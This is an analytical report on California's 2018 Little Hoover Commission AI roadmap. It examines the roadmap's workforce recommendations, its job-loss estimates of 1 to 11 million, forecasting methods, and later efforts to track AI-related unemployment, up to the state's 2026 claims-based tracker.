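# The Little Hoover Commission's 2018 AI roadmap for California: jobs, training and education

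## The 2018 report and how it was made

In November 2018 the Little Hoover Commission, California's state oversight agency, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California*, a plan for how the state should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The report covers privacy, biased algorithms, wildfire prediction and the state's own use of AI, but much of it is about work. The Commission thought AI could affect between 1 million and 11 million California jobs. It found that the state's job data were too poor to show which ones, but asked the Governor and Legislature to start preparing workers and students anyway.

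### An agency that can only advise

The Legislature created the Commission in 1962 to help lawmakers and the Governor run state government more economically. By law it is bipartisan and has 13 members: nine from the public, two from the state Senate and two from the Assembly, the Legislature's lower house. According to the California state budget's *8780 Milton Marks Little Hoover Commission*, the Governor appoints five of the public members, the Legislature appoints the other four, and all nine are unpaid.

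The Commission can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. It sends its findings to the Governor and Legislature, and when a lawmaker turns a recommendation into a bill, it supports that bill in the Legislature. It can also follow up later on what was done. It did so with a second AI report, published in December 2024, which covered only state government's own use of AI. GovTech's *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report* describes the Commission's plan for a hearing on how far the state had carried out that report's nine recommendations.

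### The hearing, the meetings and the survey

For the 2018 study, the Commission held one formal hearing, in January, and two advisory committee meetings, in May and August. Its staff went through hundreds of articles and white papers. The Commission didn't make its own forecasts, so what it wrote about jobs depends heavily on whom it invited and what it read.

The January hearing gave employment a prominent place. GovTech listed the speakers beforehand: the consulting firm McKinsey and the nonprofit California Forward on how technology disrupts occupations, a law professor on policy, two researchers on AI for social problems such as HIV among homeless youth, and two witnesses on the pros and cons of automation. One of that last pair, Atkinson (2018), spoke for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes innovation. In *Testimony of Robert D. Atkinson*,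 he called the fear of mass unemployment a "techno-panic" and argued that higher productivity has historically coincided with lower unemployment. Firms cut costs, he reasoned, competition forces them to cut prices, and customers spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs. The other witness, Annette Bernhardt of the U.C. Berkeley Center for Labor Research and Education, didn't predict mass unemployment either, and told the Commission that large-scale automation might not arrive in the near or medium term. She worried about who would bear the changes, since women, immigrants and workers of color hold many of the routine and manual jobs at highest risk. Both wanted the state to help workers through the transition, but Bernhardt also thought public policy could steer the speed and direction of adoption, while Atkinson warned lawmakers against slowing AI down.

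In May the Commission heard from unions representing nurses, truck drivers, grocery workers and service employees, and from the government economists who produce job statistics. The August meeting included a Microsoft policy director and a researcher from a state university institute.

Between those two meetings, in July, the Commission surveyed 84 state agencies about AI, and 25 replied. Twenty of them (80 percent) said they did not use AI, and nearly 23 percent said they intended to within a decade. (Twenty-three percent of 25 isn't a whole number, so presumably a few agencies skipped that question.) The reported uses were modest: a chatbot at the Secretary of State's office, automatic processing of notification templates at the Public Employment Relations Board, and a program at the Office of Administrative Law that put statutory due dates on a calendar.

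This is weak evidence for the Commission's conclusion that state government was unprepared. Fifty-nine agencies never answered, including the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation. That department was using a risk-scoring program called COMPAS in parole decisions, as the Commission itself noted, and this was arguably a more consequential use than any in the replies. The survey also covered only agencies' own operations, so it provides little information about jobs in the rest of California.

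### What the Commission meant by AI and automation

The Little Hoover Commission defined AI as a quality of any program that can "sense, reason, act and adapt like humans." The definition is deliberately broad and covers both programs that learn from data, such as spam filters, and programs that don't, such as an autopilot that can land a plane. The Commission described automation as the older and wider practice of replacing repetitive human tasks, physical or mental, with purpose-built technology. AI extends that practice to more complex sensing and reasoning.

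Calo (2018), one of the January witnesses, wrote in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* that AI is an umbrella term without a consensus meaning. He said this makes policy hard to write because the people involved can't agree on what they are regulating. The agency survey gives his point some support, since whether a program that calendars due dates counts as AI depends on who fills in the form.

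The Commission also distinguished narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, from general AI, a smarter-than-human system that works across many areas of thought. It judged that narrow AI was already widely used and that general AI was "likely several decades away or more." Atkinson had gone further, saying that general AI within a century was about as likely as an asteroid destroying the earth. The Commission added that deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's progress, might make systems increasingly general in the longer term. Its advice on work nonetheless focuses on narrow systems, which take over some tasks and leave the rest to people.

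### The ten recommendations

Four of the ten recommendations are about work, and two others contain a clause on it.

| No. | Addressed to | What the Commission asked for | About work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governor | Appoint an AI special adviser in the cabinet, who would write a strategic plan for state government | In part: the plan should cover changing job requirements and soften AI's effect on jobs through training and apprenticeships |
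| 2 | Governor and Legislature | Require a chief AI officer in each state agency or standalone department | No |
| 3 | Governor and Legislature | Encourage chief AI officers in independent offices, such as the Controller's and the university boards | No |
| 4 | Governor and/or Legislature | Require each agency to plan its use of AI | In part: plans should include ways to minimize the impact on jobs and job classifications |
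| 5 | State government, school districts, public universities, subsidized training providers and regional workforce bodies | Create and carry out a comprehensive plan to prepare future workers | Yes |
| 6 | The state of California | Collect better data on jobs and skills, and share them | Yes |
| 7 | Governor and Legislature | Create an expert AI commission to run demonstration projects in state services | No |
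| 8 | Governor and Legislature | Encourage AI investment and research within an ethical framework | No |
| 9 | Governor and Legislature | Improve data on at-risk jobs, and consider a new state survey on automation | Yes |
| 10 | Governor and Legislature | Promote apprenticeships and training for private and public employees whose jobs AI may displace or transform | Yes |

The Commission can't make anyone act, so it matters who each recommendation is addressed to. Recommendations 9 and 10 go to people who can sign an order or pass a bill. Recommendation 5 goes to many institutions, several of them largely independent of the Governor, and puts none of them in charge. It also doesn't name the community colleges, though the Commission discussed them at length elsewhere and they presumably belong among the training providers. Recommendation 6 goes to "the state of California" without specifying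 who in the state should act.

The recommendations are also mildly worded. The Commission asks lawmakers to consider requiring a survey in Recommendation 9 and to "promote" training in Recommendation 10. None of the four work recommendations includes a cost or a deadline, although the Commission wanted a policy agenda under way in early 2019. It also left lawmakers a list of open questions about the workforce, starting with how many jobs California would gain and lose, and of what types.

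### A new governor and two failed bills

The roadmap's opening letter is dated November 27, 2018. Gavin Newsom was due to succeed Jerry Brown as governor in January, and the Commission wrote expressly for the incoming administration. It had reason to look past Brown's administration, because two bills on related subjects had just failed.

Senate Bill 1470, by Senator Henry Stern, would have created an eight-member Commission on the Future of Work to research technology's impact on workers and propose a policy framework by November 2019, covering regulation and taxation among other things. Like the Little Hoover Commission, it would have been only advisory. The California Legislature's *Commission on the Future of Work* (2018) sets out the bill's history. The Senate passed SB 1470 by 39 votes to 0 in May, when it dealt with a program for at-risk youth that had gone without funding since 2002.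 Stern rewrote it in June, after it reached the Assembly, so the unanimous vote was not a measure of support for a commission on work. The California Labor Federation sponsored the new version, nobody registered opposition, and legislative staff put the likely cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, a small sum in California's budget. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 16, and it went no further.

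Assembly Bill 2596 passed its final votes 39 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2018) page. It would have required the Governor's business development office to prepare a five-year economic strategy, supported by a study covering training programs and apprenticeships. Governor Brown vetoed the bill in late September, writing that he didn't believe "an ongoing costly study and report" would add anything. In *Governor Brown's Veto of AB 2596*, Broome (2018) replied on behalf of the Greater Sacramento Economic Council, one of the bill's sponsors, that California had lacked such a strategy since 2002, and promised to try again with the next governor.

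The Commission discussed AB 2596 when considering whether lawmakers were preparing for AI. This is a stretch, because the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *California Economic Development Strategic Action Plan* (2018), refers to new technologies in general and never mentions AI. Brown's veto is therefore better evidence of his impatience with studies than of his views on automation.

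The Commission criticized California for falling behind other states that had already set up bodies like the one SB 1470 proposed. Indiana and Washington had task forces on the future of work. Massachusetts had a commission on digital innovation and lifelong learning, Vermont had a task force on AI, and Hawaii had a working group on whether to pay every resident a basic income. The Commission also wrote that New York lawmakers had created an AI commission in December 2017, but its endnote cites only a bill. The comparison shows that California was slower to form such groups, but the Commission gave no example of a worker any of them had helped, and in 2018 most were too new to have helped anyone.

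California soon caught up in forming committees. In 2019 Stern reintroduced his proposal as the California Legislature's *Commission on the Future of Work* (2019), and a committee held that bill as well. But Newsom established a Future of Work Commission by executive order the same year, and the California Future of Work Commission's *The Present and Future State of Work in California* (2019) came out of its first meeting that September. The Little Hoover Commission's advice also appeared in another 2019 proposal, Assembly Bill 594. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 594 (Salas)* (2019) describes a chief AI officer and an AI commission, both close to what the roadmap had recommended. The bill's digest (California Legislature, 2019) refers to workers whose jobs AI may have "displaced or transformed," which is the wording of Recommendation 10.

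### How the press and employers' lawyers took it

The Commission's announcement, which YubaNet (2018) carried on November 28, opened with money and competition with other governments. The Commission's chair, Pedro Nava, said California must not be "flatfooted" and repeated the figure of 1 to 11 million jobs. GovTech's *Watchdog Report*, in the government technology trade press, began with the claim that California's labor market was unprepared for AI. Its reporter included the point that more jobs would change than disappear, but also wrote that the Commission had defined AI as labor force automation, which the Commission had taken some care not to do.

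Lotito and Scherer welcomed the report in *A Roadmap for the Future of Work*, which they wrote for Littler, a law firm that represents employers. Their support is somewhat surprising, since the report asks for more government surveys of business. They passed over most of the material on government services and singled out Recommendations 5, 6, 9 and 10. They saw retraining as the central workplace challenge and argued that employers could do a great deal, but that a robust response would also need public money. Littler had helped launch a coalition of employers on that premise, so it had an interest in welcoming a report that urged the state to act on training. Still, its support suggests that the work recommendations didn't threaten any particular group.

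Techwire's *Oversight Group Offers Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* reports that the Commission later found California had "since made progress," with the example of a forum on AI that the Department of Technology started in fall 2020. The forum is for people interested in AI projects and does not retrain workers.

### Losing a job and having it change

Automation can cause displacement, in which workers lose their jobs, or task change, in which machines take over some of their tasks and they keep their jobs but do different work. The Little Hoover Commission illustrated task change with bank tellers, who moved on to other customer services after cash machines took over routine transactions. Bernhardt told the Commission that such incremental changes would probably affect more workers in the coming years than large-scale automation would.

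Lotito and Scherer described two ways software can change a worker's tasks. In upskilling, it takes over the simpler tasks and the worker has to learn harder ones. In deskilling, it takes over the harder tasks, so the worker's existing skills lose value and wages tend to fall.

The share of tasks that a machine could do isn't enough to predict how many workers it will displace, because displacement also depends on demand and on what the employer decides. Suppose ten clerks each spend 40 percent of their hours on data entry, and their employer buys a program that does all of it. The remaining work would occupy six clerks. The employer could dismiss the other four, let the number fall as people retire, or keep all ten if customers want more of what the clerks do with the freed hours.

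A displaced clerk needs an income and probably a new occupation, while a clerk whose tasks have changed needs training on the job, perhaps during working hours. A count of clerks would show the four dismissals but miss ten people doing new work under an old job title. The Commission explained more than once that losing a job differs from having its tasks change, but its best-known number doesn't distinguish the two, because a job that AI "affects" may either disappear or change.

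## Estimating how many California jobs AI could affect

The two ends of the Commission's range of 1 million to 11 million jobs measure different things. The low end is roughly the number of jobs that machines could take over completely, and the high end is roughly the number in which machines could do about a third of the work, so both figures could be true at once. The Commission gave no date for the range and described it only as "within the realm of possibility."

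### Where 1 million and 11 million came from

The Little Hoover Commission explained its calculation in an endnote. It multiplied the number of employed Californians, which the state's Employment Development Department put at 18,783,600, by two national percentages. These came from McKinsey, which estimated that less than 5 percent of jobs would become fully automated, and a 2013 Oxford study, which put 47 percent of US employment at risk.

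The low end of the Commission's range, 1 million jobs, is 5 percent of 18,783,600 (939,180), rounded. The high end, 11 million, matches 60 percent (11,270,160), a figure that also comes from McKinsey. The Commission's text gives it just before the range, as the share of jobs that might change. Most likely the Commission calculated the high end from this figure and then cited the wrong study. The study it cited gives 47 percent, or 8,828,292 jobs, which would have made the range 1 to 9 million.

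The bigger problem is that McKinsey counted occupations, not jobs, in its January 2017 report, *A Future That Works*. It found that existing technology could do all of the work in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, and at least 30 percent of the work in about 60 percent of occupations. Some occupations employ hundreds of thousands of Californians and others a few dozen, so 5 percent of occupations could be much more or much less than 5 percent of jobs.

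If McKinsey's 800 occupations covered everyone working in California, the average occupation would have about 23,500 workers, and 5 percent of the list would be 40 occupations. If those 40 were of average size, as the Commission implicitly assumed, they would employ about 939,000 people. With 5,000 workers each, they would employ 200,000, and with 60,000 each, 2.4 million. The 60 percent figure also depends on how many people work in each occupation. Both figures assume that California has the national mix of occupations, which is doubtful for a state with so much farming, film and software.

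McKinsey's "fewer than 5 percent" was also an upper limit, but the Commission used it as the bottom of a range. At the top of the range, the Commission left out the 30 percent threshold. Even if 11.27 million Californians did work in those occupations, machines could do at least 30 percent of their work, which is the working time of about 3.4 million people. That is a lot of work, but it doesn't mean that 11 million people would lose their jobs.

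The confusion between occupations and jobs predates the roadmap. Bernhardt (2018), in *Little Hoover Commission testimony on New Technologies and the Future of Work*, wrote that McKinsey had found fewer than 5 percent of "jobs" at risk, though she described the 60 percent figure correctly, including its threshold. The Commission also described the 60 percent figure correctly in its employment chapter, but got it wrong in the introduction, where most readers would have found it.

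### How the national forecasters worked

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) had a group of machine-learning researchers judge whether computers could do all the work of each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those answers, using nine job characteristics from a federal database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. Occupations above 70 percent counted as high risk and employed about 47 percent of American workers.

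This is a share of employment, so the Commission could at least have multiplied it by a number of workers. But the method puts everyone in an occupation at risk or no one, and it depends heavily on those 70 judgments. Frey and Osborne thought automation might be possible in "perhaps a decade or two" and made no attempt to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate. (The Commission's reading list dates the study to September 2017, which makes it look four years newer than it is.)

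For its January 2017 report, McKinsey split occupations into about 2,000 activities and asked which ones existing technology could perform. Its 5 and 60 percent figures therefore measure technical feasibility and don't predict when automation would happen. McKinsey estimated adoption separately, and thought half of the world's work activities might be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years.

McKinsey's December 2017 report, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, tried to estimate adoption by 2030. The Commission summarized the American result as a loss of 39 million jobs "and displacement of approximately 23 percent of workers." These are the same finding, since 39 million is 23 percent of about 170 million, roughly the size of the workforce. The Commission listed the 39 million as an example of "moderate job loss," which seems an odd description of nearly a quarter of the workforce. The figure came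 from McKinsey's middle scenario and left out new jobs; in the fastest scenario, the loss was 73 million. Bernhardt told the Commission that, according to the same research, job creation could offset the American losses by 2030 if government invested enough.

The lowest forecast came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that Atkinson led. He testified that "at most" about 8 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation by 2024. The Commission dropped "at most" and so presented his upper limit as an estimate. Atkinson didn't explain how ITIF had arrived at 8 percent, except to say that some technologies replace workers and others help them. He also forecast that at most about 20 percent of jobs would be automated over the next decade or two, with another 50 percent difficult to automate and 30 percent extremely difficult. The Commission didn't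 use this longer-range forecast.

| Forecast | What it counts | Share | By when | Same share of employed Californians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Workers in occupations at high risk | 47% | Perhaps 2023 to 2033 | 8.8 million |
| McKinsey, January 2017 | Occupations that machines could do entirely | Under 5% | No date | Can't be converted |
| McKinsey, January 2017 | Occupations in which machines could do at least 30% of the work | About 60% | No date | Can't be converted |
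| McKinsey, December 2017 | Jobs displaced, before counting new ones | 23% | 2030 | 4.3 million |
| Atkinson, for ITIF | Jobs at high risk | At most 8% | 2024 | 1.5 million |
| Atkinson, for ITIF | Jobs automated | At most about 20% | 2028 to 2038 | 3.8 million |

### What the witnesses disagreed about

Atkinson thought the 47 percent estimate was vastly exaggerated. He pointed out that Frey and Osborne's high-risk list included fashion models, and that industries with more at-risk workers had recently tended to have slower productivity growth (a correlation of −0.26). I don't think the correlation shows much, because a new technology may have the most left to automate in industries where older machines couldn't do the work.

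Atkinson's better argument compared the predicted job losses with past productivity growth. If 53 workers can produce what 100 did before, output per worker has risen by 89 percent. Atkinson put that at 3.1 percent a year over 20 years and noted that productivity grew faster in the 1960s, when unemployment was very low. So even losing 47 percent of existing jobs over two decades wouldn't be outside historical experience, provided that demand grew and displaced workers found other work. This is a good reply to predictions of mass unemployment, but it doesn't help to identify who would lose their jobs or what they would earn afterward.

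History also supported Atkinson. Congress held hearings on automation in 1955, and President Johnson appointed a national commission on it in 1964. In the early 1980s the economist Gail Garfield Schwartz predicted that AI might leave as much as 20 percent of the workforce unemployed within a generation. None of these fears came true. Atkinson's technical arguments were weaker. He thought AI would have to be cheap to replace workers, and that McDonald's wouldn't put a multimillion-dollar supercomputer in every restaurant. But a restaurant doesn't need its own supercomputer if it can send requests to a data center.

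In its statement on the day of the hearing, ITIF predicted more "labor market churn," meaning that more workers would have to change jobs or occupations. Michael Chui of McKinsey similarly told the Commission that he expected "mass redeployment" rather than mass unemployment.

Bernhardt agreed that the early forecasts were alarmist, but for a different reason. Most assessed only whether a machine could do the work, while adoption also depends on costs, organizations and politics. She gave the example of grocery checkout clerks, whose displacement analysts had predicted since the late 1990s, with little effect by 2018. She thought home delivery and meal kits might matter more, because they could move work from unionized stores to warehouses with temporary staff and worse conditions. A forecast of automatable jobs would miss that shift because it doesn't require a robot to replace a clerk.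 She was careful about the longer term and passed on engineers' warning that people overestimate technology's effects at first and underestimate them later.

The unions were also worried about the quality of the jobs that would remain. Sara Flocks of the California Labor Federation described a trucker who loses a union job at UPS and ends up doing gig work for Amazon. That person still counts as employed in job statistics. Tia Orr of the Service Employees International Union described a new state system meant to automate enrollment in Medi-Cal, California's health program for people with low incomes. It crashed on its first night, and employees had to contact the applicants.

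Economists disagreed about wages too. Some economists the Commission cited expected technology to eliminate middle-income work, such as bookkeeping and production, while low-paid and high-paid jobs grew. Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, saw no proof that automation had caused inequality or stagnant wages. If these researchers were right, the unions could still be right about bad jobs, but employers' bargaining power would be a more likely cause than automation.

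Optimists about automation liked to cite bank tellers. Frey and Osborne gave tellers a 98 percent chance of being automatable, yet banks still employed hundreds of thousands of them decades after cash machines arrived. The usual explanation is that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more. But this depended on customers wanting more branches, and teller employment fell once people could bank on their phones. The example shows only that employment can hold up for a long time after a task is automated, which is less reassuring than people usually take it to be.

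### The trucking study

In September 2018 Bernhardt's center at Berkeley and the nonprofit Working Partnerships USA published a study of self-driving trucks. It was probably the most useful job estimate the Commission had, because it covered a single industry in detail, including the work drivers might do next. According to the Commission, the researchers found that autonomous trucks could replace as many as 294,000 non-specialized long-distance drivers nationwide. The jobs at risk included some of the best-paid in trucking and many more with moderate pay.

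Press reports at the time predicted the loss of millions of driving jobs. The Berkeley number is much lower because the researchers looked at what different drivers do. In January, Bernhardt had previewed the field research and said that truckers who haul specialized freight or deliver small shipments were unlikely to lose their jobs to autonomous trucks in the foreseeable future. City streets are also much harder to automate than highways. The researchers imagined trucks driving themselves almost constantly between cities while human drivers drove the local part of each trip and went home at night. Online shopping would add to the demand for local drivers.

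So the total number of driving jobs might hold up reasonably well. But local and delivery drivers often had low wages and poor conditions, and companies might hire them as independent contractors who supply their own trucks. The researchers therefore recommended job standards that would guarantee a living wage. The study's figure of 294,000 is an upper limit, and the harm depends largely on what the new local jobs pay.

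### Testing the forecasts

ITIF's forecast of 8 percent by 2024 was the only dated forecast whose period had fully ended by December 2026. It is hard to check because a job "at high risk" may still exist, and nobody has a count of such jobs for 2024. The first decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast ended in 2023, and the second ends in 2033. McKinsey's 39 million forecast runs to 2030. McKinsey's 5 and 60 percent figures and the Commission's range have no end date.

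Atkinson's unemployment forecast has held up so far. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 percent, well below the postwar average. It also showed that hiring had stalled.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also still few. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The total is about half of 1 percent of McKinsey's 39 million. The count could be too high, because executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because a company that stops replacing people who leave doesn't announce any layoffs.

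Research on exposed occupations, those whose tasks AI can do or help with, suggests that job totals may miss effects on some groups of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after late 2022, but no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption across the whole economy in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. Both results can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to change national employment figures much. But it is hard to separate AI from other reasons that companies hired fewer young people in those years.

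Low unemployment is good evidence that AI hasn't already caused mass joblessness, but it is poor evidence about how much of today's work AI could do, so it doesn't refute the feasibility estimates. Employers may not yet have automated a job that a machine can do, as was true of grocery checkout for many years. When they do automate, a displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job still counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

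### From routine work to office work

In 2018 most forecasters thought routine work was most at risk from automation. McKinsey's examples were processing data, operating machinery and preparing fast food, and it considered managing people, applying expertise and social interaction much safer. Atkinson gave laying a carpet and designing a marketing campaign as examples of tasks that would be extremely difficult to automate.

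Programs that generate text and images have made expert and creative work, such as marketing, much more exposed to AI, while carpet layers still look fairly safe. The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn't Coming for Everyone's Job After All* describes a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which found white-collar professionals more at risk than lower-skilled workers. The article reported that AI could automate some tasks in 80 percent of jobs and at least half of the workload in about 20 percent. But the study measured exposure, counting a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it took by at least half without lowering quality. Treating exposure as automation repeats the roadmap's mistake in a new form, because a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may draft more contracts.

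Frey and Osborne revised their views in 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* summarizes their new paper, in which they said that remote jobs were more likely to be automated and that skill at communicating in person would become more valuable. They still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, but expected easier content creation to increase competition and lower wages. They also thought most firms would keep a person involved because AI makes errors. That last prediction is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on how reliable the technology is.

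In 2026 Goldman judged that AI was holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that employment in construction tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI has, for now, increased demand for some manual workers. A state that used the 2018 forecasts to decide whom to help would have started with machine operators and fast-food cooks, and might well have overlooked graphic designers.

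## Monitoring which jobs AI is changing

The 2018 forecasts identified the wrong occupations, so California needed a way to observe what was happening to jobs as AI spread, but it didn't have one. The state's official projections extrapolated from past trends, and the employer surveys behind them had no question about automation.

### How California projected jobs in 2018

The method came from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes ten-year estimates of national employment by industry and occupation. In outline, BLS estimates how many people each industry will employ, then divides them among occupations using the industry's staffing pattern, the share of its workers in each occupation. Suppose insurers employ 1,000 people, 200 of them clerks, and BLS expects the industry to grow to 1,100. There will be 220 clerks if the staffing pattern stays the same, but 110 if software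 halves the clerks' share. The projection for an occupation therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst notices that the pattern is changing.

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) made two-year and ten-year employment projections for the state and its regions. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) didn't impose a strict method, but EDD used BLS software and so adopted its built-in assumptions.

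The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumed that the business cycle wouldn't change, that broad social and demographic trends would continue, and that the supply of labor would match demand. The Little Hoover Commission thought these assumptions were arguably faulty. The last one matters most for AI. If a model assumes that everyone who wants work will find it, it can predict which occupations will grow or shrink, but not mass unemployment. This is still a sensible way to look ten years ahead, since nobody can time a recession that far out.

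In one place, the Commission overstated its case by writing that the models wouldn't account for the rapidly developing effects of automation. In its employment chapter, it acknowledged that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did allow for familiar kinds of automation, such as self-checkout machines and cash machines. BLS didn't allow for large, long-term changes caused by smarter machines.

Some of EDD's own data came from voluntary employer surveys, which many technology firms ignored, so the state probably knew least about the companies most likely to adopt AI early. EDD also had no separate unit to study why an occupation had grown or shrunk.

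### Two alternatives

Instead of using the BLS software, Washington State's employment department had designed its own economic model to try to capture trends within particular industries while still meeting BLS reporting requirements. This showed that a state could depart from the federal method, but the Commission gave no evidence that Washington's projections were more accurate. Even a better model could not detect automation from surveys that don't ask about it.

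The other alternative, already operating in California, was the community colleges' Centers of Excellence for Labor Market Research. The Centers adjusted the state's projections with their own modeling, surveyed employers occasionally and talked to them directly. The Commission thought these methods gave the Centers more accurate and timely information. An interviewer can ask, for example, why an employer has stopped hiring bookkeepers, which a count of bookkeepers doesn't show. But occasional surveys of selected industries don't provide a continuous record for the whole state, and expanding the Centers' role would have required legislation. Neither Washington's model nor the Centers appear in the Commission's recommendations.

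### Would an extra survey question have worked?

In Recommendation 6, the Commission asked the state to collect better data on jobs and skills and share it widely. State agencies would share data with one another by default, as long as they protected privacy, and with private companies when the benefits exceeded the risks. The Commission hoped the data would help the state reduce income inequality and unfair differences between regions, but it didn't specify what new data to collect.

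In Recommendation 9, the Commission asked the Governor and Legislature to consider requiring EDD to add questions to the BLS survey about how automation, and AI in particular, affected jobs. Analysts would then work out how the effects differed by region, county, sector, socioeconomic group, education, age and gender.

The requirement would have applied to EDD and not to employers, who could have ignored the new questions just as they could the old ones. Missing replies could leave the share of employers affected by AI very uncertain. Suppose EDD sends the questions to 1,000 employers and 600 reply, of whom 120 (20 percent) report that AI has eliminated or changed jobs. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12 percent (120 employers), if none of the 400 that didn't reply has had such changes, to 52 percent (520 employers), if all of them have.

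The range is always as wide as the share of employers who don't reply, here 40 percentage points, and sending out more forms doesn't narrow it. Statisticians usually give extra weight to replies from underrepresented kinds of employer. That works if the technology firms that reply resemble the ones that don't. This is hard to check, and a firm replacing staff with software has some reason not to disclose it.

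Breaking down the results by county and industry would be even harder. California has 58 counties, so sorting replies into 20 industries in each would create 1,160 combinations. With 600 replies, that would average about one for every two combinations, even before dividing them by age or education. The questions would probably still have been worth asking, because if the same kinds of employers replied each year, a rising share of yes answers would have been a useful warning even if the true level was uncertain.

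In May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered EDD to collect similar information. The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* requires the department to summarize, twice a year through 2027, what businesses report about technology's role in their hiring and workforce decisions. The order doesn't specify which businesses EDD should ask, or how many, so this could be less systematic than the survey the Commission had in mind.

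### The same gap in federal data

Four months after the roadmap, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reached much the same conclusion about the whole country. GAO's *Workforce Automation* (2019) found that federal data showed shifts in employment but not their causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) listed occupations whose share of an industry it expected to change and gave the main reasons, such as robots, but it didn't aim to include every case. A second federal database described the tasks and technologies in each occupation, but it wasn't designed to track changes over time.

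GAO had no direct data, so it used Frey and Osborne's list of automatable occupations. It found that these occupations hadn't lost jobs at a meaningfully higher rate than other occupations between 2010 and 2016, though it cautioned that effects might not have appeared yet. Industries with many such jobs were more likely to have hired engineers and programmers, which may mean they were preparing to automate.

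GAO also interviewed 16 firms that had adopted advanced technologies. Many needed fewer people in certain positions afterward, but they generally moved workers to other tasks. Those that shrank their workforces typically did so by not replacing people who left. One medical center eliminated 17 positions by using robots to carry linens and waste, and moved the workers to other jobs. The firms weren't a representative sample, but a count of layoffs would mostly miss the automation that took place at them.

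GAO recommended that the Labor Department find a way to track technology's effects on workers systematically, and the department agreed. The Census Bureau had begun asking firms about advanced technologies in a new annual survey. The bureau planned to add questions in 2019 about how these technologies affect workers, but not to measure how large the effects were.

### A tracker based on unemployment claims

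Newsom's order also gave EDD 90 days to launch a public dashboard on AI's effects on employment. The department and the California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California, released it on June 25, only 35 days after the order, so they had presumably started work on it earlier. The Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) called the dashboard an early warning system.

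The tracker uses unemployment insurance claims, so it doesn't depend on employers answering a survey. When people file a claim, they pick their last occupation from a menu. The researchers attach an AI exposure score to that occupation and count each month's claims at high, moderate and low exposure. The high group is the top quarter of scores, which includes software developers and customer service representatives, and the low group is the bottom quarter, which includes nursing assistants and heavy truck drivers.

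The score has two versions. "Potential" exposure is the measure from the OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania study, which rated how many of an occupation's tasks could be done faster with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It covers every occupation but doesn't show whether anyone in that occupation uses AI. "Observed" exposure is based on how often people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for an occupation's tasks. It reflects real use, but Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs.

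*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent before the pandemic, in 2017–2019, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. With around 50,000 claims a month from these occupations, the increase amounts to roughly 4,000 claims a month. It could be due to AI, to chance, or to more Californians working in these occupations than before.

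The increases were clearer in some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees who had worked in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than half, and claims also rose in technology-heavy industries.

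AI probably doesn't explain most of the initial jump. Few companies could have replaced many graduates within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and in the Bay Area the average exposure of claims began rising several months before the release. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Hyman and colleagues also thought post-pandemic changes probably explained the 2023 increase, but found it harder to explain why claims stayed high into 2026. Claims in the information industry, however, have since returned to their earlier level, according to UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss*.

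The researchers tested whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs. They looked at claims from former workers of six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Claims had been running at about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among highly exposed workers. About 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks, so the tracker can detect a large, sudden layoff but misses about two in five of the people involved. The test doesn't show whether the tracker would detect a company that cut a few people every month.

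The latest results, for October 2026, show no surge either. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put the three-month average of highly exposed claims at about 49,800 a month by the potential measure, down from 50,500, and at about 64,500 by the observed measure, down from 65,800. Both changes were within the normal range. Month-to-month comparisons need some care because the October averages are seasonally adjusted, unlike those published for September. The November figures are due on December 17.

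### What unemployment claims miss

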